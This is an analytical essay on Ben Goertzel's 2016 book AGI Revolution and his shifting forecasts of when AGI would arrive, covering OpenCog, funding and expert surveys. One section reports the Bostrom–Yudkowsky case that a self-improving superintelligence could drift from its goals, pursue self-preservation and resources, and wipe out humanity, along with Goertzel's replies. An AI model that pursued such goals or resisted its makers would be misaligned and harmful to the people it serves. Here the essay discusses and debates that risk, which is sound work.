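# Ben Goertzel's "AGI Revolution" (2016) and his forecasts of near-term artificial general intelligence

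## The book, its author and what it predicted

Ben Goertzel's *AGI Revolution* (2016) is a book for general readers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he uses informally for AI that can generalize beyond its training and programming about as well as people can. Goertzel is an American AI researcher who trained as a mathematician, and by 2016 he had been publishing books about machine intelligence for more than two decades. In this one he tells the story of the field as an insider and forecasts that AGI will arrive soon and change every area of human life.

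Almost all AI in 2016 was narrow AI, which performs particular tasks well but does not transfer that ability to new kinds of task. One example was a DeepMind program that had just beaten the European champion at the board game Go. Goertzel admired the result on his website that January but pointed out that Go is a closed world compared with everyday life. Human-level AGI would have roughly the general ability of an adult, perhaps with a different mix of strengths. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human, and the Singularity is the period of extremely fast change that Goertzel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expect once superintelligence exists.

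### Goertzel in 2016

According to the author's note for the book, Goertzel led the AGI Society, a research association, and the OpenCog Foundation, which ran his open-source attempt at AGI. OpenCog combines several kinds of AI around a shared store of knowledge. He was also chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, which makes the humanlike robot Sophia, and he chaired an investment firm and an AI consultancy. That summer he chaired the field's annual conference in New York, and he wrote in his invitation that a broader community than ever was taking human-level AI seriously. His own interest began early. He told Lazarus, in *Hong Kong artificial intelligence pioneer on immortality, the age of robots*, that he was reading science fiction at three and studying for a mathematics degree at 15.

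Goertzel knew the research well, but he also needed volunteers and money for his AGI project, so he stood to gain if people thought AGI was close. That's a reason to check his dates against other people's, but not to dismiss them.

Goertzel did much to popularize the phrase "artificial general intelligence", but he wasn't the first to use it. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, which had little effect on how AI researchers talked. In the following decade, Goertzel was collecting papers by people who still wanted to build general-purpose intelligence. Pei Wang recalls in Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, a short history of the field, that this ambition was only then becoming less taboo. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the name, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*.

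In the collection that resulted, Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin wrote that this body of work had never had a name. They distinguished it from ordinary AI research by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence "in the short term." A short timescale was therefore part of the idea a decade before *AGI Revolution*, though it later dropped out of the definition. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 volume on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel describe the field as research that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability that can extend to fundamentally new areas. In a 2019 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3*, Goertzel added that the existence of narrow AI was itself a major discovery. He said machines turned out to do very intelligent-seeming things in ways quite unlike a person's, so they could not transfer the skill to anything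 else.

### Publication and contents

Humanity+ Press published *AGI Revolution*, a 612-page book, in paperback on July 16, 2016, and on Kindle on August 2. The press belongs to Humanity+, a group that promotes the use of technology to extend human abilities, and Goertzel was the group's vice chair. The *Books* page on his website lists four earlier titles from the same press, including *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try* (2014). Academic publishers such as Springer and Atlantis published most of his more technical books.

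The book seems to have reached few readers. Thirteen Goodreads users have rated it, at an average of about 4.2 out of five, and two have written reviews. One reviewer was enthusiastic. The other liked the content but found the book sluggish in places and too wide-ranging in others, with many typos and misplaced photos.

According to the book's published description, Goertzel recounts how AGI went from relative obscurity to a goal of large companies and governments. He explains how he thinks the human brain works, assesses several approaches to AGI, including OpenCog, and describes his efforts to use AI against problems such as human aging. According to the description, the time for AGI is "finally near" and AGI will "soon" bring dramatic changes to society, after which machines that vastly exceed human intelligence will bring on a Singularity, "quite likely within our lifetimes."

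These phrases commit him to very little. The description gives no year for "near" or "soon" and no probability for "quite likely". "Our lifetimes" could mean Goertzel's own (he was 49) or that of a teenage reader who might live into the 2080s. The description also includes no test for whether AGI had arrived, although Goertzel (2014) had named some plausible ones in a survey of the field: the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, or a robot that can graduate from elementary school or university. If no AGI had appeared by 2040, a defender could still say that AGI was near in 2016 on the scale of human history.

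Goertzel gave firmer dates elsewhere in the same period. In *Superintelligence*, a long essay in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, Goertzel (2015) put human-level AGI one to two decades away, so between about 2025 and 2035. The experts in the surveys he was discussing expected it, on average, around the middle of the century. Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, and Goertzel thought the gap would be significantly shorter than those 16 years. His estimates therefore put the Singularity before about 2051, even if AGI comes at the late end of his range. That is a much more precise claim than the one on the book's cover, though he attached no probability to it. He wrote that the state of the art was still "pretty far from human-level AGI," and he was counting on breakthroughs to get there.

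### Jobs, aging and merging with machines

Goertzel made his most sweeping prediction about work in an August 2015 blog post. He had read a *New York Times* article about the harsh conditions inside Amazon and took it as a glimpse of the last stage of the human-driven economy. He predicted that robots and AIs would take over nearly all jobs, but that two kinds of work would remain for a while. Small groups of creative people would come up with new ideas, and large, tightly run organizations like Amazon would handle the tricky parts of putting those ideas into practice. A few years later, or at most a couple of decades, machines would make these people obsolete too.

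The forecast period starts only when the first wave of automation is over, and he gave no date for that, so the post is hard to prove wrong. As for how everybody else would live in the meantime, he hoped that some of the ideas those organizations put into practice would involve sharing resources with people whose work was no longer needed. That is too little detail for a change of this size, since he didn't say who would pay for it or why they would agree to.

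In the 2015 essay, Goertzel discussed aging without predicting a year in which it would end, and distinguished what is good for one person from what is good for humanity. It mattered a great deal to him whether a benevolent superintelligence came in 2030 or 2300, because he would probably be alive in 2030 to enjoy the benefits. For humanity as a whole, a delay of a few centuries might matter little, unless people needed AGI's help to get through the next hundred years, which he thought possible. He reasoned that someone who cared only about their own survival should want AGI quickly as long as it seemed more likely to produce a breakthrough that helped them than to kill them.

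He also hoped that people would grow more intelligent alongside AI, join their bodies to it, and eventually upload their minds to run as software. He borrowed from Kurzweil the idea that a machine takeover looks quite different if humans become the machines, slowly enough that it feels like growing into a new kind of humanity.

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis objected that any hybrid of human and machine must either hold its machine half back or become almost entirely nonhuman, because a human brain uses only a tiny part of the computing power that its matter could in principle support. In the second case, the human part would do perhaps a quadrillionth of the thinking. Goertzel granted that de Garis had a point but replied that humans have not made ants obsolete. That reply only helps people who don't merge with machines, while de Garis was asking whether anything human would be left in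 those who did.

### Bostrom's warning and Goertzel's reply

In most of the 2015 essay, Goertzel argues with two people who expected much the same technology and feared it. One was the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Goertzel thought Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had helped to alarm Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The other was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

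As Goertzel reconstructs their case, superintelligence is very likely possible, and the most likely route to it is a machine that improves itself. People will find it very hard to predict how such a machine will develop. If it can rewrite itself freely, it will probably drift away from its original goals and most likely end up with goals that have little to do with human values. Humanity then probably dies out, for the same reason ants die when someone builds on top of them. Goertzel agreed with the argument up to and including the drift from the original goals. He partly agreed that the new goals would be alien to human values, and he mostly rejected the conclusion that people would die as a result.

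The drift doesn't fit Bostrom's view well, though, because he expects a superintelligence to protect its goals, as Goertzel correctly reports elsewhere in the same essay. Bostrom worries more that the makers will choose a bad goal and the machine will stick to it. In one of his examples, a machine told to make people smile may paralyze their faces into permanent grins. Two general claims support this worry. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a very clever machine need not be wise or kind. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that a wide range of final goals call for the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and gathering resources. Pursuing those could bring a machine into conflict with people whatever its final goal. Bostrom's concern also did not depend on AGI being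 close. As Goertzel put it, even a 1% chance that the optimists were right about timing would make this a major risk.

Goertzel's main reply was that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had shown that a catastrophe was possible but talked as if they had shown it was likely. He argued that people will design the first AGIs, teach them and work with them, and that later systems will grow from that starting point. In his view, AGIs therefore won't be a random sample of possible minds, even if most possible minds would be indifferent to humans. This is a good answer to the claim that doom is almost certain simply because so many conceivable minds would not care about us. It is a weaker answer to the example of the smiles, where people choose the goal and get something they never meant.

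Goertzel answered the standard example in this debate, a superhuman machine that fills the universe with paperclips, by questioning Bostrom and Yudkowsky's picture of a mind as a system that maximizes a fixed reward. He preferred an account by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, who call intelligence "open-ended". In their account, a mind is a self-organizing process that keeps revising its goals as it deals with the world, much as a child comes to care about new things while growing up. On this view, a vastly superhuman machine is very unlikely to devote itself to something as stupid as making paperclips. Goertzel added that if powerful AIs ever did compete, the winners would probably be those willing to build successors quite unlike themselves, which would put an AI that insisted on preserving its goals at a disadvantage.

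If machines outgrow foolish goals, the paperclip story is less plausible, but they might also outgrow their goodwill toward people. Goertzel accepted that nobody could guarantee they wouldn't. He advised building systems that are cooperative by nature and taking part in their development, instead of looking for a proof that their goals will never change.

Goertzel still expected AGI to do more good than harm, largely because of the dangers he saw in other technologies. He thought that small groups were gaining the means to do more and more damage, for instance with engineered pathogens, and that Bostrom played this down. He considered the odds of AGI killing everyone "not that high" and the odds of it saving people from terrorists with advanced weapons "pretty high." It might do so as an "AGI Nanny," a temporary guardian that would police dangerous technology while more advanced AGI developed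 at a measured pace. He admitted that this would be a police state of a sort, but he imagined one with compassionate ethics and no material scarcity.

A Nanny able to police the whole world would itself have to be safe, and Bostrom doubted that anyone could ensure this, so the Nanny can't count as a separate reason for optimism. Goertzel also criticized Bostrom and Yudkowsky for using words like "probably" without numbers, but he gave no numbers for his own odds. He did say that his view was an intuition and that neither side could prove its view.

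The two sides also disagreed about who should build AGI. Bostrom had considered a tightly controlled international project, perhaps with its scientists physically isolated from the outside world. Goertzel thought governments could never run such a project, and he quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called it a highway to tyranny. He wanted open-source development, with many teams and many AGIs keeping one another in balance. He conceded that a dictator or a terrorist group could copy the code, but he bet that they would progress much more slowly than the worldwide community of developers. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, promising open-source AI and backed by a billion dollars, Goertzel wrote on his website that its founders had come to the right conclusion about safety.

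## Why Goertzel expected AGI soon

Goertzel's early dates depended on five claims, each building on the one before. He believed that existing ideas and computers were good enough for AGI, so most of the remaining work was engineering. OpenCog, or some other design that combined several kinds of AI, could supply the general intelligence. He expected a robot with a toddler's understanding to be a "Sputnik moment" that would attract funding, as the Soviet satellite had for the American space program. Getting from toddler to adult level would take at most five years, and superhuman AI would follow within a few more years.

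A forecast that depends on five fairly likely claims can still be unlikely. If, for illustration, each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only about one third. AGI could also arrive early by some other route, but then OpenCog's design would not be the reason.

### Was only engineering left?

In a 2009 interview, Goertzel estimated that developing AGI would require $3 million a year and about a dozen researchers. That is roughly the budget of a small software company, so he must have thought that most of the hard thinking was already done.

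Goertzel made the case at length in *AGI Initiative R&D Funding Proposal* (2013), a December proposal to a foundation of the financier Jeffrey Epstein. He argued that the founders of AI had failed to build human-level intelligence because their hardware, software and concepts were inadequate, and that all three had since improved so much that the job now needed only "courage and persistence". He budgeted $80 million over eight years, mostly to pay a staff of 80. Computers would cost $150,000 in the first year and $500,000 a year by the end, less than 4% of the total budget. He thought $2.5 million to $3 million a year, close to his 2009 figure, could be enough if he moved most of the work to a company in Addis Ababa.

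The same proposal gives reasons to doubt that only engineering was left. Goertzel called the design complete but conceded that it left many "medium and lower level" algorithmic problems open. Some items on his to-do list were ordinary programming, such as merging several rule engines into one. Others were research, such as getting the reasoning system to choose its next step by learning from its past inferences. Nobody could know in advance how long that would take or whether it would work well enough.

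His view of the hardware changed too. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) wrote in *OpenCog Hyperon* that OpenCog was developed when researchers lacked the computers and data for rapid experiments, and that progress therefore came mainly from thinking about concepts. If a shortage of computing had held the project back, a plan that spent almost nothing on computing was probably a bad one, though they didn't say that AGI was impossible on the machines of 2013.

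### How OpenCog was supposed to work

CogPrime is Goertzel's design for a thinking machine, and OpenCog is the software in which he and his colleagues were building it. In *CogPrime Overview*, Goertzel (2012) blamed the lack of AGI so far on poor integration of algorithms. He thought that general intelligence depends on structures that emerge across everything a system knows, and that no single known algorithm produces them, so researchers had to combine several. This was hard because different communities had developed the algorithms on different principles and tuned them for different tasks.

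This is why he thought a collection of narrow programs would not do. Suppose someone connects a speech recognizer, a route planner and a chess program. Each can pass its finished results to the others, but none can help another that gets stuck halfway. Goertzel wanted parts that worked together as closely as the organs of a body, and he called this "cognitive synergy". OpenCog's shared store of knowledge, the Atomspace, is a network whose nodes and links carry weights. CogPrime divides memory into six kinds and assigns a process to each:

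| Kind of memory | Process | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) | Draws uncertain conclusions from what the system knows |
| Skills | MOSES | Evolves small programs by varying the ones that work best |
| Events | Internal simulation | Replays past situations and imagines new ones |
| Attention | Economic Attention Networks (ECAN) | Shares out processing time and memory through an artificial economy |
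| Goals | A hierarchy of goals | Guides the choice of actions |
| Senses | DeSTIN, a deep learning system | Finds patterns in what the system perceives |

In one of Goertzel's examples, an agent has to surprise someone called Bob with a structure made of blocks. MOSES evolves candidate building procedures, and the internal simulation runs each one so the agent can estimate how surprised Bob would be. Meanwhile, attention spreads from the tower the agent is building to its memories of earlier towers and of people who have seen them. When one process is learning very slowly, the system can often convert the relevant knowledge into another kind of memory and let a different process work on it.

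The idea is plausible, but the only real test is to build the whole system. In a 2013 interview Goertzel said that OpenCog had five employees and that they had coded perhaps 40% of the design. Much of the synergy was in the part they hadn't finished. PLN already worked with the attention system, but that December Goertzel still listed connecting MOSES to PLN and to the pattern-searching component as future work. OpenCog also couldn't carry out two procedures at once and resolve conflicts between them. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) still discussed where the "potential" for synergy existed. For instance, a process that was grouping concepts badly could use PLN or MOSES to find new links between them. The paper left a detailed account of synergy in the design for later.

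OpenCog had produced some results by then. In 2007 and 2008, a variant controlled virtual dogs that learned tricks by imitation and reward and responded to simple English, though Goertzel granted that they were not nearly as intelligent as real dogs. His team then used OpenCog to control a small humanoid robot, but he called its connection to the robot's perception and movement software "extremely simplistic." The commercial successes came largely from single components, such as MOSES, which found patterns in genetic and financial data. These were useful applications of narrow AI, but they provided little evidence about whether the components would produce general intelligence together.

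The project later ran into problems of scale and ease of use. Goertzel and colleagues recalled that two developers connected OpenCog to a deep learning library and found the combination inefficient, because OpenCog was much slower than modern neural-network software. Around 2020 the team began to consider the near-total rewrite that became Hyperon. On the old main code repository's page, OpenCog's developers describe the code as "very far" from AGI and obsolete since 2021, although they had moved the best parts elsewhere.

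Nobody has shown that cognitive synergy can't work, because the system meant to test it was never finished. The evidence against Goertzel's schedule is stronger, because his team decided to rebuild OpenCog's foundations after more than a decade of work on it.

### The robot toddler

Goertzel aimed for a small child's intelligence first because he thought AI mainly lacked a toddler's common sense. Software could already calculate far better than people, so a machine with both abilities would be well on its way to adult-level intelligence. A robot that played and talked would also presumably impress people unfamiliar with probabilistic logic, and so could create the Sputnik moment.

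A project timeline, *Creating Robots with Toddler-Level Intelligence*, starts in May 2013. In the first six months, the team would use OpenCog to control a small robot from Hanson Robotics and try it on the vocabulary part of an intelligence test for young children. In the next six, they would work on getting the robot to recognize objects and answer questions about them. The Hong Kong government helped pay for work of this kind. *Funded by Ben Goertzel*, an entry in LittleSis, a database of funding and personal ties, lists a grant for 2013 and 2014 that covered six programmers working on OpenCog, with a focus on robots.

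The roboticist David Hanson, working with Goertzel and others, also sought money from the public for a robot called Adam Z1. They planned to give it the intelligence of a three-year-old in a year and a half, as Streams reported in *Robot Adam Z1, Building A Robot With the Intelligence of a Three-Year-Old*. The robot was meant to play with blocks, draw pictures, talk, respond to people with suitable facial expressions, and carry out its own plans.

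Goertzel's December 2013 proposal was far more cautious. Even with the full $80 million program, he didn't expect a robot to pass a test for three-year-olds until the end of the fifth year. A video game character, which doesn't have to deal with real cameras and motors, would pass such a test in the third. If that schedule was realistic, 18 months was much too short for a project still looking for money. The robotics work left OpenCog's old main repository with a crude language-processing system, several chatbots (some with robot bodies) and some software for choosing and controlling actions.

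The plan was also circular, because the toddler was supposed to attract money, but Goertzel needed money to build it. The Soviet government paid for the original Sputnik before anyone had seen a satellite, and OpenCog would have needed a patron similarly willing to fund something that had not yet been demonstrated.

### From toddler to adult and beyond

Goertzel wrote his roadmap to human-level AGI, *From here to AGI* (2014), with Gino Yu, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University who also worked on the robot projects. They proposed to develop one system for six uses at once: controlling game characters, controlling mobile robots, analyzing genes, holding conversations, proving theorems and learning programs. They thought this variety was critical for keeping the system general, because a team with only one application is likely to shape its software around it and end up with narrow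 AI. They acknowledged the "profound difficulty" of estimating the time, but projected that the work could take a decade or less.

The 2013 funding proposal sets out a year-by-year plan for the same six uses. In the first year, a game character would plan and build things out of blocks. By the fifth year, it would pass an intelligence test for five-year-olds. In the sixth year, it would pass one for eight-year-olds, while the robot left the lab and learned to get around city streets. In the seventh year, the system would talk about science and human relations like a ten-year-old. By the end of the eighth year, it would score well on an ordinary adult IQ test, hold adult-level conversations and prove theorems from every area of undergraduate mathematics.

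On this schedule, the game character goes from a three-year-old's level to an adult's in five years, which matches the upper limit Goertzel gave in interviews. It goes from a five-year-old's level to an adult's in the last three years. Goertzel called this a "smaller leap" than the first five, because he expected the team to have solved the hardest design problems by then and to spend most of its time teaching.

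Goertzel may have been right that a child's common sense is the hardest part. His argument is weak where it assumes that the methods that produced a toddler-level AI would also take it to adult level without major new ideas. OpenCog had made no comparable advance; its virtual dogs, for example, hadn't become virtual children. Goertzel conceded that it was hard to predict how such a sophisticated system would learn, but thought he could conjecture the results "with reasonable solidity".

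The step to superhuman AI relied on the machine improving itself. Goertzel expected CogPrime, once it was advanced enough, to do this through methods including automated theorem-proving and supercompilation, which rewrites a program into an equivalent one that runs more efficiently. Greater efficiency would help, but it wouldn't by itself give the machine better ways of reasoning. His milestones for the eighth year are also hard to reconcile. The system would be improving its own algorithms, yet its other programming milestone was writing "simple scripts" for Linux. A programmer at that level could not normally improve an AI that experts had spent years on.

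### Would more money have helped?

Goertzel co-authored *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, the field's conference in Washington in March 2009. All but four were active in AI research. Respondents estimated when AI would pass the Turing test, solve problems as well as a third grader, do science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and exceed human intelligence. For each milestone, they gave a best guess and the dates by which they thought it 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% likely. They then considered how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year.

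The median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, according to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts. Assuming billions of dollars in funding changed the predictions by only a few years. Because of a typing error, some respondents read $1 billion instead of $100 billion, so nobody can use the answers to work out how much time a given amount would save. The broad finding that funding made little difference probably still holds, since even $1 billion is more than 300 times what Goertzel wanted each year.

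Many respondents thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, which money doesn't reliably buy. This view also counts against the claim that only engineering was left. Others expected a large increase in funding to go to the wrong projects or turn researchers into administrators. Several pointed to well-funded failures such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Goertzel and colleagues judged their skepticism about funding sincere, because the respondents would have gained most from it.

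None of this directly contradicts Goertzel's request for $3 million a year. The first few million could matter far more than the next few billion, and several respondents favored modest grants to a variety of groups. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version of the survey, reported particular doubts about concentrating large sums on a few approaches. Most respondents also shared Goertzel's preference for a design that integrates several techniques. One respondent wrote in a 2010 blog post, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, that the right people could build AGI in ten years for well under $500 million. Because the government wouldn't know who those people were, he suggested spending $2 billion to $4 billion on many teams and gradually shifting the money to the most promising ones.

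The survey is stronger evidence against the Sputnik claim, that a surge of funding would make the field move much faster. Goertzel could reply that the respondents were imagining money without a successful robot toddler, which would show investors which design to back. But then his argument depends mostly on the robot, which was never built.

The respondents were probably more optimistic than AI researchers in general, as AI Impacts points out, since they had chosen to attend a conference about AGI. Even so, moving their median a few years earlier would still not give AI an even chance of passing the Turing test until the 2030s.

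### Did the money arrive?

Goertzel made his early forecasts conditional on funding. At first, he clearly did not get the funding his 2009 forecast depended on. Four years later, he had five employees instead of a dozen researchers.

Goertzel ran SingularityNET, a company that was setting up a marketplace for AI services. In December 2017, it raised $36 million in about 60 seconds by selling digital tokens to the public, out of $361 million in demand, according to the company's announcement in FinSMEs' *SingularityNET Raises $36 Million in 60 Seconds to Build Next Generation AI* (2017). Goertzel wrote in *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI* that he had "finally gotten some significant funding" behind his "AGI visions."

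It is unclear how much of the $36 million went to OpenCog. SingularityNET was built on the OpenCog platform (VentureBeat, *SingularityNET talks collaborative AI as its token sale hits 400% oversubscription*), but it also had a marketplace to develop and run. The money would have covered the 2009 budget for 12 years, but it was less than half of the $80 million in the 2013 proposal. The cheaper version, with most of the staff in Ethiopia, would have cost $20 million to $24 million over eight years. If about two-thirds of the money went to OpenCog, Goertzel had what he said he needed, but if most of it went to the marketplace, he could still say that nobody had properly funded his design.

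Goertzel can't use that excuse for his 2013 forecast. He exempted himself only if OpenCog "and all other comparable projects" lacked funding, and he named DeepMind as a promising one. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 and kept funding its research, so at least one such project had plenty of money. Goertzel had picked out DeepMind himself, which counts against the objection that it wasn't comparable because it relied much more on neural networks than OpenCog did. A forecast about when AGI will arrive also doesn't depend on who builds it. His 2013 forecast can therefore be scored whatever happened to the proceeds of the token sale.

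## How his dates moved from 2009 to 2026

Goertzel has publicly forecast AGI for about two decades. He usually put human-level AGI eight to twelve years away when he assumed that he or someone like him would get enough money, and those dates kept moving later. His forecasts without that assumption stayed close to 2029, the year Kurzweil chose in a 2005 book.

Goertzel was already giving short timelines before the 2009 interview. The writer Calum Chace reports in *Never work with children or animals … or humans* that Goertzel argued in a mid-2000s talk that people could reach the Singularity in a decade if they really tried.

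His forecasts since 2023 come mostly from podcasts and the press, and some are better evidence than others. He gave a range himself in Koetsier's *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, an interview from just before a summit on beneficial AGI in Panama City in early 2024. He gave one again that autumn in TechRadar's *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’*. Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* covers his closing talk at the summit. He spoke to Geoff Nielson in *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, some time after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Goertzel (2026) put a date in writing that January, in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*.

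Other people's summaries are weaker evidence. The range in SuperDataScience's *The (Short) Path to Artificial General Intelligence, with Dr. Ben Goertzel* (2023) comes from the host's introduction. The show notes for Wilser's *A Conversation with the AI Pioneer Who Coined ‘AGI’*, an undated podcast probably from 2025, give one to three years. They also list "1–3 years? 2029?" as a topic, so the two men may have discussed both. A chapter heading in Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate online by June 2026, gives 2029.

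| When | Milestone | Forecast | Condition or caveat | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Singularity | Within 10 years | People really try | Chace |
| 2009 | AGI | 80% within 10 years (by 2019) | Generous funding | Interview |
| 2009 | AGI | 70% within 20 years (by 2029), 98% within 30 (by 2039) | Funding stays at its 2009 level | Same interview |
| 2013 | Human-level AI | By 2025 | OpenCog or a comparable project has funding | Interview |
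| December 2013 | Human-level AGI | Within 8 years (by the end of 2021) | $80 million | Goertzel, funding proposal |
| 2014 | Human-level AGI | A decade or less (by 2024) | A team follows the roadmap | Goertzel and Yu |
| 2015 | Human-level AGI | One to two decades (2025 to 2035) | Needs breakthroughs | Essay on superintelligence |
| December 2017 | Toddler-level AGI | 2023 to 2025 | He would be "pretty surprised" otherwise | Interview |
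| July 2023 | AGI | 3 to 7 years (2026 to 2030) | Nobody knows for sure how to build it | SuperDataScience |
| Early 2024 | AGI as able as a very smart human | 3 to 8 years (2027 to 2032) | "We're not there yet" | Koetsier |
| March 2024 | Human-level AGI | Most likely 2029 or 2030, possibly 2027 | He "could be wrong" | Live Science |
| Autumn 2024 | Human-level AGI | 3 to 5 years (2027 to 2029) | One or two years not impossible | TechRadar |
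| Probably 2025 | AGI | 1 to 3 years (2026 to 2028) | Notes also mention 2029 | Wilser |
| After August 2025 | Human-level AGI | 2029, plus or minus 2 or 3 years | Nobody can be exact | Nielson |
| January 2026 | Human-level AGI | 2027 or 2028 | 2026 possible but not probable | Goertzel |
| By June 2026 | AGI | 2029 | Chapter heading only | Shapira |

### Which dates slipped

Goertzel's forecasts that assumed generous funding slipped by about a year for every year that passed. In 2009 he thought that such funding would probably produce AGI by 2019. In 2014 he and Yu still put it up to a decade away, or by 2024. He could attribute the delay to funding, since most of it hadn't come. But if the forecast period restarts whenever the funding fails to arrive, the forecast can never be missed. His 2013 date of 2025 is the exception, because it also covered other people's projects.

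His 2009 forecast without extra funding has held up much better. It gave a 70% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 98% chance by 2039, so if 2029 ends without AGI, the same figures imply a 93% chance of getting it by 2039. They also imply that he expected to reach even odds well before 2029. That point came in about 2020 if the yearly chance was constant, and later if it grew over time. His central date has therefore slipped by up to about nine years in the 17 years since the interview.

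Between 2015 and 2024, Goertzel's predicted wait for AGI shortened by about nine years, roughly the time that had passed. The middle of his 2015 range was 2030, 15 years ahead. In March 2024 he named 2029 or 2030 as the most likely years, five or six years ahead.

The toddler forecast leads to nearly the same date. Goertzel expected toddler-level AGI in 2023 to 2025 and allowed at most five years to get from toddler to adult, which gives human-level AGI by 2028 to 2030. The toddler date was later than in his funding proposal, in which a robot would pass a test for three-year-olds by the end of 2018 if work began at once. If the proposal's five years are counted from the token sale of December 2017 instead, they end at the end of 2022, at most three years before the newer forecast.

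By 2024, however, none of the main reasons he gave for his date involved a robot toddler. He had kept the date while changing his argument for it. Perhaps two separate lines of reasoning coincidentally agreed, but he may also have been attached to Kurzweil's 2029 and found new reasons to believe in it. He cited Kurzweil's date in Panama and to TechRadar, Nielson and Shapira, and he told Nielson that he would "take Ray's estimate" and add a margin. He also told Shapira that he had agreed with Kurzweil about 2029 when the 2005 book came out. If so, the end of 2021, the date he offered a potential funder in 2013, was the date he thought funding could make possible.

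The milestones he predicts also vary, so a difference of a year or two between interviews may mean little. The system in the funding proposal would eventually pass college classes and work independently as a research scientist. He described AGI to Koetsier as having the general intelligence of "a really smart human on their best day," a higher standard than an average adult. The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, acknowledges in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

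### Other forecasters at the time

In 2009 Goertzel was far more confident than the surveyed attendees of AGI-09, his field's conference. He was 98% sure of AGI by 2039, while the median respondent gave AI only an even chance of passing the Turing test by about then. The milestones aren't identical, but that can hardly explain so large a difference. In 2015 his dates were still much earlier than the surveyed experts' average.

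By 2024, other prominent researchers were also predicting that AGI could arrive soon. In *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*, Al-Sibai compared the forecast in Goertzel's Panama talk with two others. In late 2023, Shane Legg had repeated his view that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in May 2023 that it was five to 20 years away (2028 to 2043), but that he wasn't very confident. The years Goertzel considered most likely were slightly later than Legg's date and near the early end of Hinton's range.

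Legg's forecast is also the easiest of the three to check. He had kept the same year and probability for more than a decade, whereas Goertzel in Panama gave a most likely date and an early one without saying how probable either was.

### The 2024 argument and Novella's objection

Live Science reported that Goertzel gave the Panama summit three reasons to expect human-level AGI within three to eight years. The first was Kurzweil's modeling, which is based on the exponential growth of technology and predicts a date of 2029. The second was the rapid improvement of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks trained on vast amounts of text that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. The third was his own work on Hyperon, the redesign of OpenCog, which would use LLMs as one component among several.

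Oddly, Goertzel cited LLMs as evidence while denying that they would become AGI. He guessed in conversation with Koetsier that the type of network behind them might make up 20% of a finished AGI. He argued that LLMs are good at recombining what people have already written but poor at reliable multi-step reasoning. He wanted logic systems for that reasoning and evolutionary methods, of the kind used in MOSES, for originality.

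LLMs could still bring AGI closer by attracting money. Goertzel said that researchers working on these other methods found it "way easier" to raise funds than before ChatGPT, although neural networks still got most of the resources. ChatGPT had, in effect, become the Sputnik moment he once expected from a robot toddler. He also admitted that LLMs had surprised him. He now believed they might make 80% to 95% of jobs obsolete, an economic impact so broad that he had thought only AGI could have it.

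A few days after the talk, the neurologist Steven Novella argued against Goertzel's forecast in *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024), saying that exponential growth in one technology at one time is not a general law. Airliners have not become faster in 50 years, and talk of rapid progress two decades ago did not produce a hydrogen economy. He also thought Goertzel was counting the same evidence twice, because Kurzweil's curves and the argument from recent gains in LLMs both extrapolate from fast growth.

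Novella found Hyperon the most persuasive part of the case, since the brain also combines specialized systems. But nobody knew whether linking many narrow programs would produce general intelligence or just a collection of narrow programs. Goertzel had conceded that he might be wrong and that AGI might need something like a quantum computer with a million qubits, which Novella called "a pretty damning admission." Novella, who described himself as a non-expert, guessed that AGI was 20 to 30 years away, which meant 2044 to 2054, and expected it to take people by surprise.

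Goertzel's quoted range of three to eight years was for human-level AGI, and he expected radically superhuman AI "within a few years" after that. Novella thought the range was for superintelligent AI, and the headlines in Live Science and Futurism also attached 2027 to superintelligence or the Singularity. But Novella doubted the date for AGI as well, so correcting this mistake doesn't answer his criticism.

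Kurzweil's case for 2029 doesn't need every technology to grow exponentially. Goertzel told Shapira that Kurzweil expected an ordinary computer to have roughly the capability of a human brain by then, and software to catch up. The history of airliners shows that a technology's growth can stop, but it doesn't show that growth in computing was about to. The weak point in Kurzweil's case is the software, because a computer as powerful as a brain still needs the right program. Goertzel's answer to that problem was Hyperon, which he was still building in 2024.

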